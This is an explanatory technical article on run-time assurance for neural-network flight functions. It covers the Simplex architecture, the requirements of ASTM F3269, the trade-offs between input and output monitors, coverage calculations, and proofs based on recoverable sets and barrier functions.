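# Monitoring the Inputs or the Outputs of Learned Flight Functions in Run-Time Assurance

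## What is run-time assurance, and why would a learned flight function need it?

Run-time assurance (RTA) keeps a machine safe while it operates. A monitor checks a function that engineers cannot fully verify, and a simpler, verified backup takes over when that function is leading the machine into danger. RTA is used in aircraft, road vehicles and spacecraft. Interest in it has grown because neural networks can now find a runway in a camera image or choose a manoeuvre to avoid other traffic, but the usual procedure for approving flight software does not work on them.

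*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the unverified function was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked from the aircraft's path and the position of the ground, without any information about the pilot's state of mind.

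When a neural network replaces the pilot, a monitor can still watch the aircraft or the commands sent to it. It can also check whether the data going into the network resemble its training data. The two approaches catch different failures and require different evidence, so anyone seeking approval for such an aircraft has to decide how much to rely on each.

### How authorities approve ordinary flight software

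A catastrophic failure has to be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of about one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹). No test programme can show that directly, since a billion hours is around 114,000 years. Aviation authorities therefore also ask for evidence that the developers built the function with a rigour that matches the harm it could do. This is called design assurance, and the degrees of rigour are called design assurance levels. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. A safety assessment of the whole system sets the level for each function.

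For software, developers usually follow DO-178C, a document from the US standards body RTCA. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer who uses DO-178C has to meet every objective for the assigned level.

The aim of those objectives is to show that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else", as Darren Cofer of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace puts it in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). To show that the software implements its requirements, engineers take a requirement such as "sound a horn if the aircraft is low with its wheels up", write code for it, record which lines serve which requirement (tracing), and test each requirement. Showing that the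 software does nothing else is harder, because a test of what it should do can easily miss something else that it does. So developers measure structural coverage by running the tests derived from the requirements and looking for code that never ran. Such code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a behaviour that nobody asked for, and the developers have to find out which.

Safety-critical software in airliners has to meet a strict form of this measure, called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the horn, that takes three tests: low with wheels up (horn), high with wheels up (silence), and low with wheels down (silence). Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports that many developers in an industry survey called the requirement difficult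 and its cost exorbitant. Still, such testing is a good way to find unexpected behavior in handwritten code, where different situations send the program down different branches.

### Why a neural network does not fit

The code of a neural network is short. It multiplies the inputs by a table of numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes everything to the next layer. What the network does depends on these numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusted until the network's answers fitted a large set of examples. No engineer chose the weights, and no one can say which requirement a particular weight implements. Cofer states that nothing in the source code of such a component traces to design intent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two standards bodies that are drafting guidance on machine learning in aviation,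 similarly contrasts software that people design for other people to audit with a low-level design that a machine produced.

Structural coverage also fails, because a neural network achieves it too easily. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Full coverage therefore doesn't rule out unwanted behaviour, which lies in the network's response to some untested image rather than in an unexecuted branch that coverage analysis would reveal.

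The difficulty with a learned flight function is that nobody has written down what its answer should be for every image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), concedes that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down in the conventional way. Some people attribute the difficulty to randomness instead. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the working group behind the draft guidance, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree, arguing that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable and that similar inputs get consistent responses. They seem to be right about a network whose weights stay fixed after training, because it will give the same answer to the same image on every flight.

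Authorities have responded by starting with less critical functions. The FAA has agreed on a means of compliance for a small Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, a level D function. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned components at level A or B. The joint draft from SAE International and EUROCAE also goes no higher than level C, and it covers only networks that learned from labelled examples before entering service. It was due to be published in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, due on December 31. A study of what reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers by trial and error, would need is due in June 2027.

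A neural network that lands an aircraft or flies it around traffic, where a mistake could kill people, has no agreed route to approval by itself. RTA is meant to shift the burden of proof from the network to the parts around it, but authorities still have to accept this case by case. EASA does not give a learned component a lower assurance level merely because it sits inside a larger system.

### The Simplex architecture

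Run-time assurance is older than learned flight functions. In the 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to let factories and defence systems upgrade their control software without shutting down. The standard protection against faults was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, saw that voting made upgrades nearly impossible, because an improvement to a minority of the copies would be outvoted, while a bug in an upgrade to the majority would bring down the system. Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, let a new and possibly faulty controller run the equipment while a trusted one stood by. In a demonstration, they let visitors insert bugs into the software that balanced an inverted pendulum, and reported that the changes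 could improve the control but not make it worse.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Lui Sha summed up the design in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the general method as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

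Simplex has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller that normally flies the aircraft, a simple verified controller that can replace it, and decision logic that monitors the situation and chooses which one is in control. In ASTM F3269, the industry standard for RTA on aircraft, the untrusted controller is the complex function and the verified backup is the recovery function. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used neural networks as the untrusted controller on a pendulum and a small rover. More recently, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, proposed Simplex as the run-time layer for vehicles that use large general-purpose AI models.

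*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses a sorting program to explain why it can be safe to run unverified software. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting routine correct but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if it has permission only to rearrange the items, not to change, add or delete them. A checker then goes through the result once to confirm the order, and a timer stops the routine if it takes too long. If the result is late or out of order, the slow routine sorts the items instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast routine is, and Sha notes that it could even be a person sorting by hand.

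Often nobody can inspect a single elevator command and say whether it is correct. Sha's decision logic instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft from the state it would be in after the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is wrong. If it might not, the decision logic rejects the command. The proof that this keeps an aircraft safe depends on knowing which states are recoverable. Sha's example from service is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the 747 with more than 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. Sha also describes a flight guidance system at level C that steers an autopilot at level A. Aviation had therefore found ways to let less trusted software command more trusted software well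 before anyone proposed doing so with a neural network.

Run-time assurance (RTA) is attractive for learned functions because the safety argument does not depend on how the untrusted part works. Developers can retrain a network or make it ten times larger without having to verify the backup again, as Hobbs and colleagues emphasise. They add that RTA should increase confidence in safety but does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

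Cofer wonders whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They evidently can for pulling up before hitting the ground, but this is less obvious for landing in haze with a camera. A simple verified function that could land in the same haze would leave little reason to have the network, so the backup would more plausibly be a climb away from the runway. The backup also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine responds, so the original Simplex design may no longer work.

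### Four places to look

The decision logic needs something to go on. Cofer lists four places where a monitor can look, which reduce to three kinds of monitor.

| Where the monitor looks | What it looks for | Kind of monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Data entering the network | Conditions in which the network performs poorly or which its training did not cover | Input monitor |
| The network's internal state | Patterns of activity that go with low confidence or poor answers | Model monitor |
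| The network's output | Values that break fixed bounds or contradict one another | Output monitor |
| The state of the aircraft | A breach of the flight envelope, a geofence or the runway edge | Output monitor |

The last two rows share a name because both compare a result with a limit set before the flight. An input monitor instead judges whether the data are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the network's training data, and treats unfamiliarity as a warning. This check can mislead, since a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or get a familiar-looking one wrong. A model monitor also relies on indirect signs, but takes them from inside the network.

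Simplex originally focused on outputs. Sha and colleagues also set constraints on inputs, but these mostly concerned how often a controller had to sample its data. They constrained outputs and the state of the equipment, and deliberately left out the controllers' internal state so that very different programs could satisfy the same rules. Detection of novel data came later, with learned functions.

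### Functions that command and functions that report

How much an output monitor can do depends on what the network produces. A learned controller issues commands, while a learned perception function outputs the position of the aircraft, the runway or another object for other software to act on.

Cofer describes a Collins project on collision avoidance. The network receives the position, heading and speed of its own aircraft and of an intruder, and proposes a manoeuvre as five waypoints. Suppose the two aircraft must stay 600 metres apart. A monitor can project both flight paths, find that the aircraft would pass 400 metres apart if the proposed route were flown, and hand over to a conventional avoidance function. This check uses the positions of the aircraft and an assumption about how the intruder will move, and does not depend on how the network produced the waypoints.

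Another Collins function uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, so that conventional software can steer. If the aircraft is six metres to the right of the line but the network estimates that it is one metre to the left, the steering software will turn it further right, towards the edge, even though that software has no errors. One metre is a reasonable value, so no fixed bound would exclude it. A monitor could catch the mistake only if it had the aircraft's true position relative to the line, which is what the network was meant to estimate.

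The Collins team avoided this problem by also getting position from GPS, inertial sensors and a conventional program that detects the painted line. When they deliberately used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, the monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The same problem arises with a network that turns camera images straight into steering commands, because a monitor can check those commands only if it has another source for the aircraft's position. If the camera is the only source, an output monitor has little to compare the network's output with. Checking the image itself then becomes more attractive, although an unfamiliar image is only indirect evidence that the output is wrong.

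## What does ASTM F3269 require, and where does it put the monitor?

ASTM F3269 puts the monitor on the output side. ASTM International publishes voluntary technical standards, and its committee on unmanned aircraft issued F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Under the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the monitor checks the complex function's output or the aircraft's behavior. The standard does not require checking whether a neural network's inputs resemble its training data.

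The standard describes an architecture and leaves the detailed design to the user. Its "shall" statements are mandatory for anyone who claims compliance, while its "should" statements are recommendations. A designer turns these statements into requirements for a particular aircraft, adds them to its specification and verifies that the aircraft meets them.

### The four components

F3269 calls the complex function "unassured", meaning there isn't enough evidence of rigorous development to trust it. Four assured components surround it. They need the same design assurance level as the job the complex function does, according to *ASTM F3269*, a January 2021 paper from the standard's working group by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. If a wrong command from the complex function could be catastrophic, all four components need level A.

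| Component | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Input Manager | Data from sensors and other systems; sometimes the complex function's output | Checks the data and passes them to the Safety Monitor and Recovery Function |
| Safety Monitor | Checked data from the Input Manager | Decides which function should be in control |
| RTA Switch | The monitor's decision and the outputs of the competing functions | Passes exactly one output to the aircraft |
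| Recovery Function | Checked data from the Input Manager | Produces an output that keeps the aircraft safe |

Suppose a neural network steers a delivery drone that must stay at least 50 metres from a town. The satellite receiver sends the drone's position to the Input Manager, which checks it and passes it to the Safety Monitor. The monitor compares the drone's distance from the town with a limit of, say, 80 metres. While the drone is farther away than that, the RTA Switch passes the network's commands to the autopilot. If the drone comes closer, the monitor selects the Recovery Function, the switch passes on that function's commands instead, and the drone turns away.

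The switch must respond only to commands from the monitor. The Recovery Function must have its output ready when it is selected, and it may use only assured data, so a backup that reads raw camera images would not comply. A system can have several recovery functions, such as a turn, a landing and a parachute, but the monitor then needs an order of priority for choosing among them.

### What the Input Manager checks

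The Input Manager uses two kinds of check to protect the assured components from bad data, although it sounds like an input monitor.

Data conditioning looks at individual values. Is this a number? Is it within range? Does the message have the correct format? The Input Manager can drop an invalid value, bring it into range or mark it as out of range. Dynamic consistency checking compares independent measurements, using a known model of how the aircraft behaves. If the altimeter shows a drop of 100 metres in ten seconds, for instance, the vertical speed sensor should show a descent of about ten metres per second. (The standard's own example of a consistency check is a compass heading that should lie between 0 and 360 degrees. That is really a range check, so the line between the two is blurrier in the text than in the definitions.)

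Six requirements govern the component:

- **IM-001** lists what it must accept: assured data, unassured data and, when the monitor checks the complex function directly, the complex function's output.
- **IM-002** requires data conditioning on all unassured data.
- **IM-003** requires dynamic consistency checking on all data.
- **IM-004** and **IM-005** send the results to the Safety Monitor and the Recovery Function.
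- **IM-006** adds measures of data quality, such as accuracy, update rate and delay.

None of the six sends checked data to the complex function. The standard also names eight interfaces between the parts of the system, and none is specifically for data entering the complex function.

A network trained to find runways in summer images might receive a picture of a snow-covered runway that arrives on time, in the correct format, and with every pixel value in range. The Input Manager might catch a corrupted image, but it would have no basis for rejecting this one, even if the training data contained no snow. To detect the problem, it would need a description of the training data to compare the picture with, and F3269 does not require one.

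The Input Manager may also handle the network's output. In January 2021 the working group was still discussing whether that output should pass through the Input Manager on its way to the monitor, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. The published edition routes it that way because the output is unassured data, and a corrupted value could disrupt the monitor that is supposed to catch it. The switch still receives the output directly from the network.

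### What the Safety Monitor watches

Requirement SM-003 determines where the monitor looks. The monitor must continuously evaluate the behaviour of the "Larger System", which is whatever the RTA system protects, usually the aircraft. ASTM allows it to do so by monitoring any of the following, or any combination of them:

- the complex function's output
- the RTA output, which is whatever leaves the switch
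- the behaviour of the larger system.

For the delivery drone, the complex function's output is the network's steering command. A monitor that reads this command can flag a turn towards the town before the drone begins to turn. A monitor that reads the drone's behaviour, meaning its actual position and speed, reacts later, but it also detects when wind or a jammed control surface pushes the drone towards the town while the network's commands are fine.

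The RTA output is the same as the network's output while the network is in control. After a handover, the RTA output shows what the backup is doing, and the network's output shows whether the network has gone back to giving acceptable commands. A monitor that may return control to the network can use both.

Inputs to the complex function are not on the list. The omission seems deliberate, because other parts of the standard also focus on behaviour. SM-004 requires the monitor to detect behaviours which indicate that the larger system will leave its safe state. The standard also defines the monitor's purpose as "discovering misbehavior of the Complex Function", and a network does not misbehave merely by receiving an unfamiliar image.

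The worked examples in the appendices also rely on outputs or behaviour. One is a ground collision avoidance system like the one on the F-16, with the pilot as the unassured function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe three others. Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed an autopilot that keeps learning during flight. The RTA system intervenes if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot is a second backup who can disengage it or take the controls. Suresh Kannan contributed an experimental aircraft on which a neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from the model engineers used to design its controller. A safety pilot takes over if something goes wrong. Christoph Torens of the German Aerospace Center contributed a cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses a geofence, so it cannot reach a populated area.

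The SAE and EUROCAE draft leaves out networks that keep learning in service, but F3269 can include one, such as the learning autopilot in the example, because the monitor and the backup stay the same while the autopilot learns.

### The limits and the four scenarios

F3269 sets two limits. The aircraft must never cross the predefined bounds, which for the drone are 50 metres from the town. Before it reaches them, at the trigger threshold, the monitor switches control from the complex function to a recovery function. Here the threshold is 80 metres from the town. The nominal region is on the safe side of the threshold, and the recovery region is between the threshold and the bounds.

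ASTM describes four scenarios, all of which start with the network in control in the nominal region.

| Scenario | What happens to the drone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | It stays more than 80 metres from the town | The network remains in control |
| b | It comes within 75 metres, and the recovery function turns it back past 80 | The network regains control |
| c | It comes within 75 metres, and the recovery function can only hold it at about 65 | The recovery function stays in control, and the drone is safe |
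| d | It comes within 75 metres, and the recovery function fails to keep it outside 50 | The RTA system has failed |

Scenario c counts as a success even if the drone never delivers its parcel, while scenario d counts as a failure even if nobody is hurt. The failure in scenario d is attributed to the RTA system, although the network flew the drone towards the town, because the designer was supposed to assume that the network might do this.

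In scenario b, if the network still selects a route through the town, the drone will fly back to the threshold as soon as the network regains control, and control may switch repeatedly between the two functions. The standard recommends preventing this "chattering" but leaves the method to the designer, who could, for example, return control to the network only once the drone is 120 metres away.

A larger gap between the two limits gives the backup more room, but it leaves the network less space to work in and causes more unnecessary handovers. The standard recommends setting the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms, and it leaves that rate to the aircraft's specification. RTAS-003 and RTAS-008 also require the designer to account for the time that detection and recovery take.

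Both limits can change during flight. The distance at which a drone must turn depends on its speed, for instance, so turning at a fixed 80 metres may be too cautious at low speed and too late at high speed. F3269 lets the system recalculate a threshold in flight, but warns that the result may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

### Where the protection applies

An RTA system protects the aircraft only where both the monitor and the backup work. F3269 calls this the RTA coverage and defines it with a formula. For each recovery function, the designer finds the set of operating points at which it can be shown in advance to keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor, the designer finds the set of points at which it can be shown in advance to detect misbehaviour. Then

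D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

where D_RF1 is the set for the first recovery function, D_M1 is the set for the first monitor, ∪ means "in at least one of these sets" and ∩ means "in both".

Suppose the drone flies at heights up to 120 metres. Its parachute works above 40 metres, and its landing function works below 30. One monitor uses satellite positioning, which is reliable above 20 metres but not lower down among buildings. Another uses a radar altimeter and works below 10 metres.

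| Height | Monitor | Recovery function | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | Radar altimeter | Landing | Yes |
| 10–20 m | None | Landing | No |
| 20–30 m | Satellite positioning | Landing | Yes |
| 30–40 m | Satellite positioning | None | No |
| 40–120 m | Satellite positioning | Parachute | Yes |

The coverage has three separate pieces, which the formula allows. But this drone could not make a delivery, because requirement RTAS-006 permits use of the system only within its coverage, and the drone would have to climb through two gaps. Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer can either develop new monitors and recovery functions to fill the gaps or prohibit operation there. Here, a radar altimeter that worked up to 20 metres and a landing function that worked up to 40 would fill both gaps.

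The formula combines all the monitors separately from all the recovery functions, so a point can count as covered even if the monitor and recovery function available there don't suit each other. For example, at 60 metres the monitor may detect that the drone is drifting towards the town, but opening a parachute in a strong wind could carry the drone there. A designer would do better to use the stricter condition in the working group's paper, that the monitor must be able to trigger a *suitable* recovery function at each point.

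### Could a novelty detector count as a monitor?

F3269 does not forbid an input monitor. The Safety Monitor can consist of several subfunctions, which may use different methods and input data. The standard also states that users are expected to tailor the architecture and that some applications may need additional components. A designer could therefore add a detector that compares camera images with the network's training data, alongside a monitor that satisfies SM-003.

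It is much harder for the novelty detector to add to the coverage. A point belongs to a monitor's set only if the monitor can be "design-time assured" to detect misbehaviour there. For a geofence monitor, the designer can establish the accuracy of the position data, calculate how far the drone travels before the monitor reacts, and test the comparison between the position and the boundary. For a novelty detector, the designer would have to show that it flags the image as unfamiliar whenever the network is about to give a dangerous answer. That is false if the network can also fail on familiar-looking images, however well the detector recognises unfamiliar ones.

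The developers would also have to build the detector to the required assurance level, because every subfunction of the Safety Monitor is part of an assured component. If the detector is itself a neural network, it has the same problem that led the designer to use RTA. A simple statistical test would be easier to verify as software, but that would show only that it calculates the statistic correctly, not that the statistic predicts the network's mistakes.

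Because the formula takes a union, adding a detector cannot reduce the calculated coverage. However, the detector can make the aircraft less useful if it triggers handovers when nothing is wrong. The standard also requires an arbitrator to settle conflicts between monitors when a design has more than one.

Input checks may fit better under RTAS-006, the requirement to stay within the coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that designers describe the operating range in whatever dimensions are appropriate, such as field of view and sensor range. A designer could include light and visibility. If the evidence for the monitor and the backup holds only in daylight, the system has to detect nightfall, which it could do with a light sensor or a clock. This would check operating conditions against limits that people chose and can test. It is a narrower task than judging whether an image is unfamiliar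 to a network, and F3269 supports it better.

### Why the 2021 edition is broader than the first

The original 2017 monitor had an even narrower scope. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows that the monitor's "sole purpose" was to watch the aircraft's state and determine whether the aircraft was exceeding its limits or was predicted to do so. Under the 2017 text, the complex function could receive data from untrusted sensors, but the diagram did not include those sensors.

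This suits a drone that might fly into a hill or out of its permitted area, but is less suitable for a complex function deep inside the aircraft. If a learned engine controller begins to overheat a turbine, the aircraft's position and speed may look normal for some time, and an engine monitor would detect the problem sooner.

The working group wanted to include such cases. Nagarajan and colleagues write that it is easy to mistake RTA for a way to certify only flight controllers, and they mention propulsion, actuators and the software that combines sensor readings as other possible uses. The group therefore replaced the aircraft with the "Larger System", which the applicant defines together with the authority, and allowed the monitor to watch the complex function's output directly. After feedback from industry and authorities on the first edition, the group also had instructions to write requirements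 that permit different designs. The title no longer includes "flight" or "unmanned", and under the new scope the practice may apply to aircraft with people on board.

The paper also says that RTA could be used at the input level, and gives the example of an algorithm that combines sensor data. Such an algorithm supplies input to the rest of the aircraft, but in an RTA system it would be the complex function, and the monitor would check its output rather than its inputs.

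The change matters for learned perception, as in the Collins taxiing network. Under the 2017 definition, the monitor could observe only the aircraft, and would have to detect that it was heading for the edge of the taxiway. The 2021 edition lets the monitor observe the network's estimate, which the Input Manager must first check for consistency with other data. The system can then detect a wrong estimate before the steering software acts on it, provided the aircraft has an independent position source.

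### Its standing with the FAA and EASA

The 2021 edition, F3269-21, is still current. ASTM lists it as active and the 2017 edition as historical, and the May 2026 contents of the relevant ASTM volume, distributed by the Japanese Standards Association, still include it.

That does not oblige an aviation authority to accept it. The FAA can accept an industry standard through a formal notice, but acceptance is tied to particular rules. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, for example, it accepted another ASTM standard, F3586-22, with some additions, as one way to meet the rule that drones must broadcast their identity. For small aeroplanes, it keeps a separate list, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), whose latest version took effect on November 18. An applicant therefore has to look for acceptance under the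 rule that governs their aircraft.

The FAA's plan for AI gives F3269 no special status. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, supports the use of industry standards in general but does not name this one, even though FAA staff helped to write it. It lists RTA as a research topic and describes it as monitoring a system's output to keep it below a preset threshold, which is also an output-side view. It raises three questions:

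1. Did the designers get the evaluation model right?
2. If the backup can guarantee safety, why isn't it the primary system?
3. How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

F3269 has a reasonable answer to the second. A backup only has to keep the aircraft safe, so it can be much less capable than the complex function. For example, a parachute is a good backup for a delivery drone even though it can't complete the delivery. The other two depend on the design. Designers following the standard have to establish coverage and develop the components to the required level, but they must produce the evidence themselves. NASA has also published preliminary recommendations on RTA, in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*.

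The FAA's proposed Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, could change this. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was due by December 7, 2026, and was still under federal review on December 3. ASTM has already prepared another standard for it, *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), updated in August, which names the proposed rule and offers a way to comply with parts of it. It relies on testing and a consistent development process, and puts less emphasis than DO-178C on tracing every requirement. F3269 dates from four years before the proposal and has no comparable link to it.

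EASA's *Formulation of means of compliance to SpecialCondition Light UAS* lists the industry standards that the agency recognises for verifying the design of light drones, and F3269 is not among them. For envelope protection, the requirement closest to what an output monitor does, the document refers applicants to EASA's own adopted material. Another European standard, prEN 4709-006, covers enhanced containment, or keeping a drone out of neighbouring areas. Applicants propose their own set of methods for EASA to agree to, so a company could still propose F3269, but it would have to persuade the agency without prior recognition of the standard.

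## How does an output monitor keep the aircraft safe without trusting the network?

F3269 requires designers to show in advance that the monitor and the recovery function keep the aircraft within its bounds, but lets them choose the method. Control engineers have a standard proof that does not rely on how the network works. It depends on the monitor never letting the network fly the aircraft into a state from which the recovery function could not keep it within those bounds.

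### Safe states and recoverable states

An aircraft can be within its bounds when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which no brakes could stop in time. A monitor that waited for the car to reach the wall would act too late, so the proof needs two sets of states. A state is everything that determines how the aircraft will move next, such as its position, speed and attitude.

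The safe set, S, contains every state within the predefined bounds. For the delivery drone, these are the states in which it is at least 50 metres from the town.

The recovery function follows a control law, a rule that gives a command for each state. The drone's rule might be to brake as hard as possible and then hover. The recoverable set, R, contains every state from which the aircraft would stay in S for ever if the recovery function took over immediately and kept control. (Hobbs and colleagues use other names. Their "constraint set" is S, and their "safe set" is a set like R.)

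R depends on the recovery function. A drone whose recovery function can brake and turn may be recoverable in places where a drone whose recovery function can only brake is not. A state is outside R if the recovery function could not rescue the aircraft from it, even if a better controller could.

The proof uses two properties of R. Every state in R is also in S, and the recovery function never takes the drone out of R. The second property holds because if the recovery function can keep the drone safe from now on, it can still do so half a second later, when it is partway through the same manoeuvre.

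### The switching rule and the proof

The monitor decides at regular intervals, for example twice a second. Each time, it computes every state the aircraft could reach before the next decision, under any command the network is permitted to give. If all these states are in R, the network keeps control for the next period. Otherwise, the recovery function flies the aircraft.

Suppose the aircraft is in R when the monitor decides. There are two possibilities:

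- The network keeps control. The rule allows this only if every reachable state is in R, so the aircraft stays in R whatever the network commands.
- The recovery function flies. It never takes the aircraft out of R, so the aircraft stays in R.

Either way, a period that starts in R also ends in R. By induction, if the flight starts in R, every period ends in R. Since R lies inside S, the aircraft never crosses the predefined bounds. This holds even if the network was poorly trained or receives an image of snow for the first time.

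A monitor that reads the network's commands can use a less strict test. Sha's decision logic and the algorithms that Hobbs and colleagues present check only the one proposed command. The same proof works, provided the aircraft carries out only that command until the next check. F3269 also allows a monitor that observes only the aircraft, but its test has to cover every permitted command because it can't read the network's next one.

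### A drone flying towards a boundary

Suppose the delivery drone is flying at speed v straight towards the 50-metre line around the town, and can brake at a metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a metres to stop. If d is its distance from the line, it is recoverable when

d ≥ v²/2a

With a = 4, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 50 metres to stop from 20. The fixed threshold used earlier, 80 metres from the town, leaves 30 metres for braking, which is enough at speeds up to about 15 metres per second.

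The switching rule must also allow for what the network could do before the next check. Suppose the drone is flying at 10 metres per second, the monitor checks every half second, and the network may accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared. In half a second of full acceleration, the drone would cover 5.5 metres and reach 12 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 18 metres, so the network keeps control only if the line is at least 23.5 metres away.

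If the monitor can read the network's command, and that command is only to hold speed, the monitor can calculate that the drone will cover 5 metres and then need 12.5 metres to stop. The network can therefore keep control down to 17.5 metres.

### What the proof assumes

The numbers in this table are for the same drone at 10 metres per second.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | What it means for the drone |
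|---|---|---|
| The flight starts in R | Induction needs a starting point | Turning the system on 5 metres from the line is too late |
| The error in the measured state is bounded | The monitor must test every state the aircraft might really be in | If the position may be wrong by 2 metres, the limit moves back by 2 metres |
| Disturbances are bounded | The backup must cope with the worst one | If wind can cancel 1 m/s² of braking, stopping takes 16.7 metres instead of 12.5 |
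| The actuators work | The backup must be able to carry out its commands | If a fault halves the braking, stopping takes 25 metres |
| The vehicle model is correct | The monitor uses it to calculate R and the reachable states | A heavy parcel may reduce braking below the modelled value |
| The network's commands stay within the permitted range | The reachable states depend on this range | A limiter must cut any larger acceleration to 4 m/s² |
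| The monitor, switch and backup work correctly and without delay | They carry out the rule | Any delay adds to the distance needed |

The bounds must also be right. If the town has grown since someone drew the map, the drone can stay within the bounds and still fly over houses.

An assurance case built on the proof needs evidence for every one of these assumptions, though none of them concerns the network's training or whether its input resembles its training data. The bound on state error is especially hard to justify if the network supplies the position, as a learned perception function does. The model's accuracy matters just as much. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. They recommend including a bounded disturbance in the model and requiring safety for every value the disturbance could take.

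### How engineers find the recoverable set

Engineers can calculate R with school physics for a drone braking in a straight line. A realistic F-16 model can have 16 state variables and nonlinear equations, so they need other methods to find R for it.

Offline reachability analysis starts with the states outside S and works backwards to find every state that leads to them. The Hamilton-Jacobi equations describe how this set of states grows, and one method is to solve them on a grid. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and 16 need 10³².

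Another method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls while the recovery function is in control. If all the states where this quantity is below some level are in S, they are all recoverable, because the quantity can't rise above that level. Hobbs and colleagues apply this to a weight on a damped spring, with position and speed each limited to between −1 and 1. Their Lyapunov function gives an ellipse of recoverable states that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some states outside the ellipse are recoverable too, but this function can't be used to prove it.

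A barrier function has to meet a weaker condition. It is positive inside a candidate set and zero at the edge, and engineers have to show that it doesn't decrease at the edge while the recovery function is in control. For the drone, d − v²/2a is a barrier function. It stays constant under full braking, so if it is positive when the drone starts braking, it stays positive until the drone stops.

With online simulation, the monitor simulates the recovery manoeuvre from the state in question and checks that the aircraft stays in S, so it doesn't need a full description of R. The manoeuvre must also end in a condition that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as a hover or, for an aeroplane, a circle clear of obstacles. Simulating online makes it easier to handle new obstacles or a change in the vehicle model. However, the prediction gets less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer, and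 a simulation that checks separate points in time could miss a brief exit from S between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider such sampling good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest finer steps or an extra margin where it isn't.

It is safer to underestimate R than to overestimate it. If the calculated set is too small, the monitor hands over early, but the proof still holds because the recovery function keeps the aircraft in the true R. If the calculated set is too large, the network can fly the aircraft into a state from which the backup cannot save it. (Anyone copying the worked example in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues should note that the printed switching condition is reversed. It would activate the backup deep inside the safe region instead of near the edge.)

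### Changing the command instead of replacing it

Handing over completely to a backup controller can be abrupt. A car whose only safety intervention was to brake as hard as possible would be unpleasant to ride in, and frequent switching can wear out actuators. A safety filter instead searches for the command closest to the network's that still keeps the aircraft recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering.

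If u_net is the network's command and h is a barrier function, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

(u − u_net)²  subject to  dh/dt ≥ −kh

where k is a positive constant. The condition limits how fast h may fall. Far from the edge of the recoverable set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it is zero and may not fall at all.

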